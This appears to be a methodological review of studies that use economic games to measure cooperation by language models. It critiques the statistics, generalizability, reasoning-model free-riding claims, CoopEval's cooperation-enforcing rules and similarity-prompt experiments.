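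GPT-5.4 mini scored each report from 1 to 5 on accuracy (agreement with the known answers), quality (method and presentation) and completeness (coverage of the seven expected sections). The researchers then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On a subset of 1,239 conditions, a second judge's scores correlated 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini's for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. Averaging over thousands of reports should cancel out random errors of judgement, but not a judge's preference for some models' writing style.

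### The two equations

The statistical analysis has two levels. For model $i$ and game $g$, the first equation treats the observed average $\bar{y}_{ig}$ as a noisy measurement of an underlying tendency $\theta_{ig}$:

$$\bar{y}_{ig} \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_{ig}, \mathrm{SE}_{ig}^2)$$

When a model's choices vary a lot between repeated runs of the same game, its standard error $\mathrm{SE}_{ig}$ is larger, and the analysis moves the model's estimate closer to the average for all models in that game. This addresses the measurement noise that weakened many of the human studies.

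The second equation predicts the score $y_{ik}$ that model $i$ achieves in condition $k$:

$$y_{ik} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha + \beta^\top \theta_i + \gamma^\top x_k + \delta^\top b_i,\; \tau^2)$$

Here $x_k$ describes the condition, such as the task and budget. The term $b_i$ contains the model's size, whether it is a reasoning version, and its results on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. Only the six numbers in $\beta$ matter for validity. Each is the expected change in the report's score when a model's tendency in one game rises by one standard deviation, with everything else in the equation held fixed.

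This design improves on most research on games. It measures the outcome outside the games, against known answers, so the games and the reports can't agree merely because they share an answer format. It also controls for ability, which addresses an obvious rival explanation, that more capable models do better at everything. The researchers checked that changing the prompt wording made little difference on average to the game results, and they published the coefficients for all six games and all three outcomes, not just the successful ones.

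### Do the signs favour cooperation?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" how well the teams perform. If so, models that make the more cooperative choice should generally produce better reports. In the table, "for" means the coefficient favours the more cooperative choice and "against" means the opposite. The commons scores count tokens taken, so a negative coefficient there favours cooperation.

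| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: more effort | +0.019, for | −0.039, against | −0.096, against |
| Collective risk: more paid in | +0.002, for | +0.013, for | −0.023, against |
| Commons: more taken | −0.065, for | +0.651, against | +0.043, unclear |
| Commons with sanctions: more taken | +0.020, against | −0.520, for | +0.311, against |
| Public goods: more to the group | −0.052, against | +0.151, for | −0.268, against |
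| O-Ring: more withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Excluding O-Ring, six of the fifteen coefficients link cooperation to better team results, eight link it to worse results, and one is unclear because its 95% interval includes zero. Cooperation doesn't predict higher completeness in any of the five games. The scores may help predict how well a model's team will do, but the signs of the coefficients don't support the simpler claim that cooperative models make better teammates.

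Even this count is somewhat too high, because the game scores don't always track cooperation. Contributing more in the collective-risk game is cooperative only up to the fair share, and several small models contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round when 1 would have been enough. In the public goods game, a model could score low by being selfish or by giving its tokens to all ten players instead of its own group.

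The researchers explain each sign after seeing it. They suggest that models taking more from the commons produce more output, which judges rate as higher quality, and that the version with sanctions measures sensitivity to punishment. Both explanations are possible, but a different set of signs could have had equally plausible ones. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) describes the same problem in research on people. Without an agreed list of the behaviour each game should predict, researchers can easily dismiss a failure as irrelevant and justify a success with an analogy. Stating the expected sign for each game and outcome in advance would have made this a much harder test.

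The two commons coefficients for quality are also too large to interpret separately. With the other predictors at their averages, the equation predicts a quality score of about 0.60 in its baseline condition. A model one standard deviation above average in taking from the commons in one version of the game, and average in everything else, would have a predicted score of 1.25, but the maximum is 1. Such a model probably doesn't exist, because models that take a lot in one version are likely to take a lot in the other. For a model one standard deviation above average in both, the two effects nearly cancel, and the predicted score rises by 0.13. Large coefficients with opposite signs are common when two predictors measure almost the same thing, so these two are weak evidence of a special sensitivity to punishment.

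One of the study's own checks gives further evidence of this. The main analysis estimates the game tendencies and their effects together, so the reports can influence the estimates of how models play. When the researchers estimated the tendencies from the games alone, most of the signs and intervals led to the same conclusions. But the commons coefficient for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418, and the coefficient for the version with sanctions shrank by about half, from −0.520 to −0.261.

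A habit of choosing large numbers could make several of these scores correlate. Some small models, such as Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose close to the maximum in the weakest-link, commons and collective-risk games. A model that always answers "10" appears fully cooperative in the weakest-link game and fully selfish in the commons game. If models with this habit also write worse reports for reasons that the ability tests miss, a game score could predict report quality without measuring cooperation.

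### Is withdrawing selfish?

O-Ring is the only game whose coefficients have the same sign for all three outcomes, and Kumar and colleagues call it their most consistent predictor. They interpret the negative sign as evidence that "resource conservation" helps a team. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on what withdrawing does in the game.

Each player's withdrawal, divided by 10, is the quality $q$ of that player's work. If the ten players withdraw $W$ units in total, a team of five produces

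$$P = 1000 \times \frac{200 - W}{200} \times q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5$$

Every player receives 20 points if both teams produce at least 50. Either way, players lose one point for each unit they withdrew.

| Everyone withdraws | Each team produces | Result | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Failure | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | Failure | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | Success | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | Success | 10 |

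Withdrawing up to 6 units helps the team at the expense of the player's own points. A player who withdraws nothing saves points but reduces the team's production to zero, and everyone loses the reward. Conserving the pool in this range is therefore the uncooperative choice. Above 6, the "conservation" reading makes more sense, because extra withdrawals are wasteful and can harm the other team. If one team's members withdraw 10 each while the other's withdraw 6 each, the second team's production falls to 47 and the whole system fails.

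A negative coefficient could therefore mean that wasteful models write worse reports, or that models that contribute less write better ones. A single straight-line effect can't distinguish the two; that would require scoring how far each model is from 6 and on which side. The full tally of signs is six for cooperation and eleven against if every withdrawal counts as a contribution, and nine for and eight against if every withdrawal counts as selfish.

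The paper's wording adds to the confusion. Its abstract credits models that "invest in multiplicative team production", but investing in this game means withdrawing units, and withdrawing more units was associated with worse reports. Elsewhere, the paper uses "withdraw from" team production to mean disengage from it. A disengaged model would withdraw few units, and the coefficients predict better reports from such a model.

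### Forty-one models or 3,473 cases?

The 95% intervals around the coefficients are narrow (−0.028 to −0.017 for O-Ring and accuracy), largely because the analysis treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as independent evidence, even though the game scores differ only between the 41 models.

To learn whether O-Ring play predicts good reports, the researchers need more models. Suppose one model often makes mistakes when it calls its software tools. It will produce poor reports in most conditions, for a reason unrelated to its O-Ring score. Running it in 100 more conditions gives a better estimate of how poor its reports are, but it is still only one example of a model with that score.

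The usual solution is to add a term $u_i$ to the second equation, which allows each model to be better or worse than its scores predict. Neither the published equation nor the full results table in the appendix includes this term, and the table gives only the overall leftover variation $\tau$. The omission is surprising because the researchers included a term for each model in their separate analysis of the games.

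Its importance depends on $\rho$, the share of the leftover variation that lies between models instead of between conditions. With $m$ conditions per model, the intervals for game scores should be wider by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

There are about 85 conditions per model on average. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, the share of the leftover variation that lies between models, but if it were one-fifth, to take an illustrative value, the intervals should be about four times as wide. None of the six accuracy coefficients would then be clearly different from zero, though O-Ring's coefficients for quality and completeness still would be.

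The equation also estimates the effects of six game scores and five measures of ability or size from just 41 models, many of them closely related. The sample contains ten versions of Qwen3, for example, and some pairs are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The number of conditions per model ranges from 6 to 179, so the models with the most conditions influence the results most.

The published analysis describes the same models it was fitted to, and it doesn't report how much accuracy the game scores add to the ability tests. A fairer test would leave out one family of models, fit the equation to the other eleven, and predict how well the missing family's teams perform. The researchers could then repeat this without the game scores. If the scores reduced the errors for unseen families, a company could have some confidence in using them to assess a new model.

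### A team with one goal

In the commons and public goods games, players earn more by acting selfishly, whatever the others do. The agents on the science teams, by contrast, shared one project and couldn't earn anything by letting another agent do the work, so even an agent that cared only about its own success would have had good reason to help.

The shared budget seems rarely to have mattered, which would limit any advantage for models that conserve resources. It was meant to create some tension, since a team that spends too much leaves less for the next one. But at the study's prices, a run with the median token counts would cost about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. The average run cost less than 50 cents for 39 of the 41 models. Larger budgets also had no clear effect on accuracy, quality or completeness.

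Prompts that told agents to reason about one another's thinking came closest to an experiment on cooperation itself. They moved play in the games closer to the Pareto optimum, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the science teams, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. If more cooperative play caused better teamwork, a prompt that made play more cooperative should usually improve teamwork too. But the effect on play was small, and the prompt may not have changed the same tendency in both settings.

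Kumar and colleagues also counted 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms in the teams' discussions. How close a model played to the Pareto optimum didn't significantly predict how often it used any category of these terms after correction for multiple tests. Counting words is a crude way to detect cooperation, but the study has no direct measure of it, such as whether agents corrected one another's errors or left enough money for the next team.

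The science tasks are better understood as a test of coordination and skill among agents with a common goal. That is still useful, because many companies will run agents that share a goal. The weakest-link and O-Ring games fit this setting best, since no player gains by deviating alone from the best joint outcome. However, higher effort in the weakest-link game was associated with greater accuracy but lower quality and completeness.

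The researchers could test cooperation under conflicting interests by keeping the science project and changing the rewards. Each team could earn points for the thoroughness of its own part while drawing on a shared budget small enough to run out. A data team that ordered one more analysis would raise its own score but might leave the writers unable to finish. If the commons game measures restraint, models that took less from the shared pool in the game should leave more money for the writers in the project. The researchers could check this from the spending records, without asking a judge to score the report.

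Kumar and colleagues recommend the games for quickly screening models before a company builds an expensive team. One pass through all six games takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. That is about seven times faster, although the paper's introduction gives the speedup as 67 times. Reliable game scores need about 20 passes, or half an hour, which is enough time for three science runs. A company with one job in mind would probably learn more from trying that job three times. The games would save time if the same scores predicted performance on many jobs, but the study tested only four, all with the same sequence of teams.

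## How far a finding extends to other games, partners and rules

Four jobs are a small sample of the work a company might give its agents, and six games are a small sample of the situations that call for cooperation. Running each game 50 times teaches a researcher much more about those six games than about the ones she left out. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out a method for this problem, called generalizability theory, which treats the conditions of a test as samples from wider sets and estimates how much the scores would change with a different sample.

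### Games and wordings as samples

Researchers use the theory to assess how far a score extends to other conditions they would have accepted just as readily, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, explains. For a cooperation rate, those conditions include the game, the framing, the partner and the run. Each can add its own variance. For example, one model may be unusually cooperative in public goods games, and another in stories about friends.

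Suppose a researcher tests many models in $n_g$ games, gives each game $n_f$ framings, and runs every pairing of game and framing $n_r$ times. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from general differences between models:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mg}^2}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_g n_f n_r}}$$

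Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models' general tendencies. The model-by-game variance, $\sigma_{mg}^2$, measures how much models' relative positions change from one game to another, and $\sigma_{mf}^2$ does the same for framings. The residual, $\sigma_e^2$, covers everything else, mostly noise between runs.

Take invented variances of 0.04 for models, 0.06 for model by game, 0.03 for model by framing and 0.10 for the residual. With one game, one framing and 50 runs, the coefficient is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.002), or about 0.30. With six games, five framings and 50 runs of each pairing, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.006 + 0.00007), or about 0.71. Other designs fall in between or below:

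| Games | Framings | Runs of each pairing | Total runs per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | 50 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 5 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.71 |

Increasing the runs of one game from 50 to 1,500 barely helps, because extra runs shrink only the residual. Thirty runs spread over six games and five framings do far better than 1,500 runs of a single prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit in benchmarks graded by a language model, where adding test items can't remove the error that arises when a particular grader favours particular systems.

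The same 50 runs of one game would have a coefficient of 0.98 if the researcher made claims only about that game in that wording. A paper that reports 0.98 can easily lead readers to think the figure applies to cooperation in general.

Leaving out a source of variance also inflates the coefficient. Suppose models respond differently to different partners, with a variance of 0.02, and the researcher uses only one partner. Including that variance lowers the coefficient for six games and five framings from 0.71 to 0.53.

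Researchers have to decide which games belong in the wider set, because the formula doesn't specify them. The tutorial describes the equivalent choice for prompts as substantive rather than technical. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three styles of prompt as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. Treating the chosen games as a sample is harder to defend, because researchers usually pick famous ones. If models' training data contains more about famous games than about others, their choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game may agree more than their choices in two obscure games would.

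The coefficient above also applies only to ranking models. To estimate a model's actual cooperation rate, a company has to account for differences between games that affect all models alike, and these can be large. Kumar and colleagues scored play from 0 at the Pareto optimum to 1 at the Nash equilibrium. Their estimates for the six games had a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 0.08 between model families. Some of that gap may come from how they scaled each game, but a single rate averaged over such different games depends heavily on which ones the researcher included.

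Finally, the variance between models is estimated from only a few models. With 25 models, the 95% interval around a variance of 0.04 would run from about 0.02 to 0.08, even if each model were measured perfectly. The 0.71 could then be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.83.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A dispute about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shows what happens when a finding rests on one game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment with people in which players of a public goods game can choose whether to play under a system of punishments and rewards.

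Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool. The program multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. If all seven joined this group, each would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt explained the rules without suggesting a goal.

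Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a player as free-riding in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
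| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Each of the four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The people in the original experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's average, but they punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

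Describing the reasoning models as contributing less fits the results better than describing them as free-riding. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini hardly ever free-rode and mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of about 10 tokens. Its average contribution increased with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. This is the study's only comparison of the same model at different reasoning settings, and it goes against the main finding, although the highest setting had only one run. The study tested only three reasoning models, all from OpenAI, so the gap between them and the other models could come from something else in how OpenAI trained them.

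Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the players' stated reasons. Arguments for cooperation appeared in 91.5% of contribution decisions by the models whose cooperation lasted and 28.1% of those by o1-mini, the one model whose cooperation collapsed. Because the second figure comes from a single model, it can't show how reasoning models in general justify their choices.

The published rules are unclear about who receives the extra 20 tokens. As written, only members of the sanctioning group receive them, and they keep whatever they don't spend, which would make joining the selfish choice. But o1-mini, which usually stayed out, earned 39.8 tokens a round. Given its contributions, it could have earned at most 29 under that rule. The program therefore seems to have given everyone the extra tokens, regardless of what the models believed when they chose a group.

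To check whether the pattern depended on the details, the researchers varied the payoffs and the wording for Llama and o1-mini, with one run of each variation. Llama contributed at least 86% of its tokens every time. o1-mini kept free-riding in most rounds when the payoffs changed, but its contributions didn't follow the incentives. It contributed least, 1.4 tokens, when the multiplier rose to 2.5 and contributions benefited the group most.

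The reworded prompt presented the game as a "community project initiative" in which members invest and choose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers describe its behaviour as largely consistent, since it still contributed much less than Llama. But a fall of 24 percentage points is large, and the prompt changed more than the names. It also told players that their earnings depended on how well the group collaborated, and asked them to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success".

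Kumar and colleagues later found no credible effect of reasoning in their 41 models. On their scale from 0 to 1, reasoning versions played 0.021 closer to the selfish end, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.110. The gap in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, 9.5 tokens against 15.4, would be about 0.29 on a similar scale. The two results really do conflict if they estimate the same effect, but the studies differ in many ways:

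| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, with all three reasoning models from OpenAI | 41 open-weight models, some in pairs with and without reasoning |
| Games | One public goods game with optional sanctions | Six games, with one average effect of reasoning |
| Return to a player on each token given to its group | 0.23 when all seven share a group | 0.40 in the public goods game |
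| Players | Seven copies that can change groups | Ten copies in two fixed groups |
| Length | 15 rounds | Usually five rounds |
| Runs | Five per model, or one | 50 per model and game |
| Adjustments | None | Size, model family and mathematical ability |

The number of games is perhaps the most important difference between the two studies. Better reasoning could move play closer to the Pareto optimum in the weakest-link game, where matching others' full effort gives the highest payoff, and further from it in a public goods game. If reasoning moved play 0.2 towards the selfish end in three games and 0.2 away from it in the other three, the average effect would be zero and both studies could be right.

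Adjusting for mathematical ability could also hide an effect of reasoning, because reasoning training improves that ability. A direct test would be to run the same models with reasoning on and off in several public goods games and several coordination games, and report the effect for each game.

### When the rules make cooperation pay

A third study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models defected almost every time in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

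This doesn't settle the dispute, because the prompt told each model to maximise its own points, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave no goal. Also, when nearly every model defects, reasoning can't lower cooperation much further. The result does show that models won't necessarily cooperate just because they aren't reasoning.

The main purpose of *CoopEval* was to compare rules that could make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. It used a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers name a price between $2 and $5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers paired the models in every combination and added one of four kinds of rule:

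- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Reputation: players change partners each round and see a record of the new partner's past play. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players propose and vote on a mediator, which then plays for anyone who hands over the decision.
- Contracts: players propose and vote on payments that depend on what each of them does.

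A contract can change which choice is better in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 points for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 point instead of 3, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

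Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these rules, apart from the simpler version of reputation, can support full cooperation in a refined form of Nash equilibrium, provided that play is likely enough to continue where there are several rounds. A weaker result covers the simpler version. In practice their effects differed greatly. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

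| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Replacing a fixed partner with changing ones removed about half of the gain from repeated play, even though players could see one another's records. In this setting, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the closest experiment with people, by contrast, participants tended to give more when help came back through third parties. A finding that a model "reciprocates" in games with one fixed partner may therefore not hold when partners change.

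The models' ranking by payoff also changed with the rule. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six models under repetition and contracts, and the least under both versions of reputation. Qwen3 earned the most under reputation but was second from last under repetition. With only three runs of each pairing, some of the smaller changes in rank may be noise. A high payoff also doesn't necessarily indicate cooperation, because a model can earn more by exploiting its partner.

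Results also depend on the mixture of partners. The researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no added rule, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more generous models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. The 0.59 for repetition therefore describes an equal mixture of these six models, and the result could be very different in a population dominated by the higher-earning ones.

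Because models were prompted to play selfishly, high scores under these rules show that they can recognise when cooperation benefits them, but reveal little about what they do when it doesn't. Models mostly gave their own gain as the reason for cooperating.

### Telling players how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed what they told models about the other player. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the *CoopEval* payoffs, they told models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own. They asked nine models for ten decisions at each level of similarity.

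Two players who think alike will probably choose alike. Suppose the partner matches the player's choice with probability $b$ and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns $2b$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation looks better when $b$ is above one half. The argument is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Decision theorists who count only what an action causes would still defect.

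When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and began always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time, using five of the models. Some changes had the predicted effect. The argument predicts that the similarity threshold for cooperation should fall to 20% when joint cooperation earns 5 points and the temptation to defect rises to match. Under these payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated at much lower levels of similarity. More reasoning made Gemini's switch to cooperation sharper without making Gemini less cooperative overall,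 which is another exception to the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation.

The models' cooperation in pairs mostly did not carry over to groups of three. In the three-player public goods game, the same reasoning again puts the similarity threshold for cooperation at one half, so adding a player should not have changed the results. But DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, Claude stopped cooperating, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards. A researcher who had tested only pairs would have expected every model except GPT-5.4 Mini to cooperate at some level of similarity in groups of three.

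The models' choices also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

The most worrying result is that models cooperated even when the similarity score was meaningless, because another agent could exploit this by announcing a high score. In one experiment, the prompt said that the score came from comparing sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

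Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to other tests. Scores from a very hard academic exam were so low that the models nearly always defected. With scores from moral dilemmas and personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, which the researchers rank just above mediation in *CoopEval*. The ranking appears to compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with averages over four games, and the *CoopEval* models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. A fair comparison would use the same games for both.

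### Forecasting choices that nobody has tested yet

A researcher could try to predict how behaviour changes with the rules and the partner. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel observed each model in 5 to 10 scenarios and used the results to forecast its behaviour in others. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcomes that the forecasts explain. The best $R^2$ in the version for an ICLR 2026 workshop is 0.70, and a later abstract also gives an average of 0.51.

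An $R^2$ of 0.51 is useful but leaves large errors. If cooperation rates across the forecast cases had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a typical error would be about 21 points. An $R^2$ of 0.70 would reduce that to about 16 points.

How far the forecasting result extends depends on what was new about the test cases. The abstracts describe them only as "held-out model behaviour" in game-theoretic scenarios. They could be new wordings of familiar games, familiar games with new partners, or games with new rules. Success with new wordings would not show that the method works on new games. The cases also do not cover work outside games, such as a software project.

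A comparison with a simple forecast would also help. Suppose half of the variation comes from the games themselves, because nearly all models cooperate in some and defect in others. Predicting that each model will do what other models do in that game would then give an $R^2$ of 0.50 with no calibration. Only an $R^2$ above 0.50 would show that 5 to 10 scenarios provide information about the particular model.

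Za and colleagues found that the same instructions to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions. A forecast that assumes an instruction affects all models alike would fail for some of them. A company that adds its own instructions should therefore repeat the calibration with those instructions in place.

### How to state a finding about cooperation

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is a good example of how to limit a claim. In its experiment, people played a public goods game in groups that included a bot, which the researchers labelled as either human or AI. The label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed. The paper limits this finding to anonymous groups whose members see only the group's total, and doesn't conclude that people treat AI and human partners alike. It reports that any effect of the label was smaller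 than 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player started with. It also notes that the result might change if people could see what the AI does individually.

Researchers who make a claim about a model's cooperation should name the model and version, the instructions, the game and its rules, and the partners. They should also report the size of the effect, its range across the variations they tried, and any likely explanation they did not rule out.

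Narrowing a claim can also make it more reliable without new data. In the invented example, six games and five framings gave a reliability coefficient of 0.71 for a claim about cooperation across all games of that kind. If the claim covers only those six games, differences between models that are specific to those games no longer count as error, and the coefficient rises to 0.89.

"Reasoning models free-ride" has none of these parts. The evidence in *Corrupted by Reasoning* supports a longer version:

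Between January and March 2025, groups of seven copies of OpenAI's o1-mini played a 15-round public goods game with an optional sanctioning group and no stated goal. They contributed an average of 5.4 of 20 tokens. Four models without reasoning training contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and two other OpenAI reasoning models contributed 9.2 to 12.6. Across eight versions of the payoffs and wording, seven of them run only once, o1-mini free-rode in 46% to 91% of its decisions. The comparison between models doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in how companies trained them.
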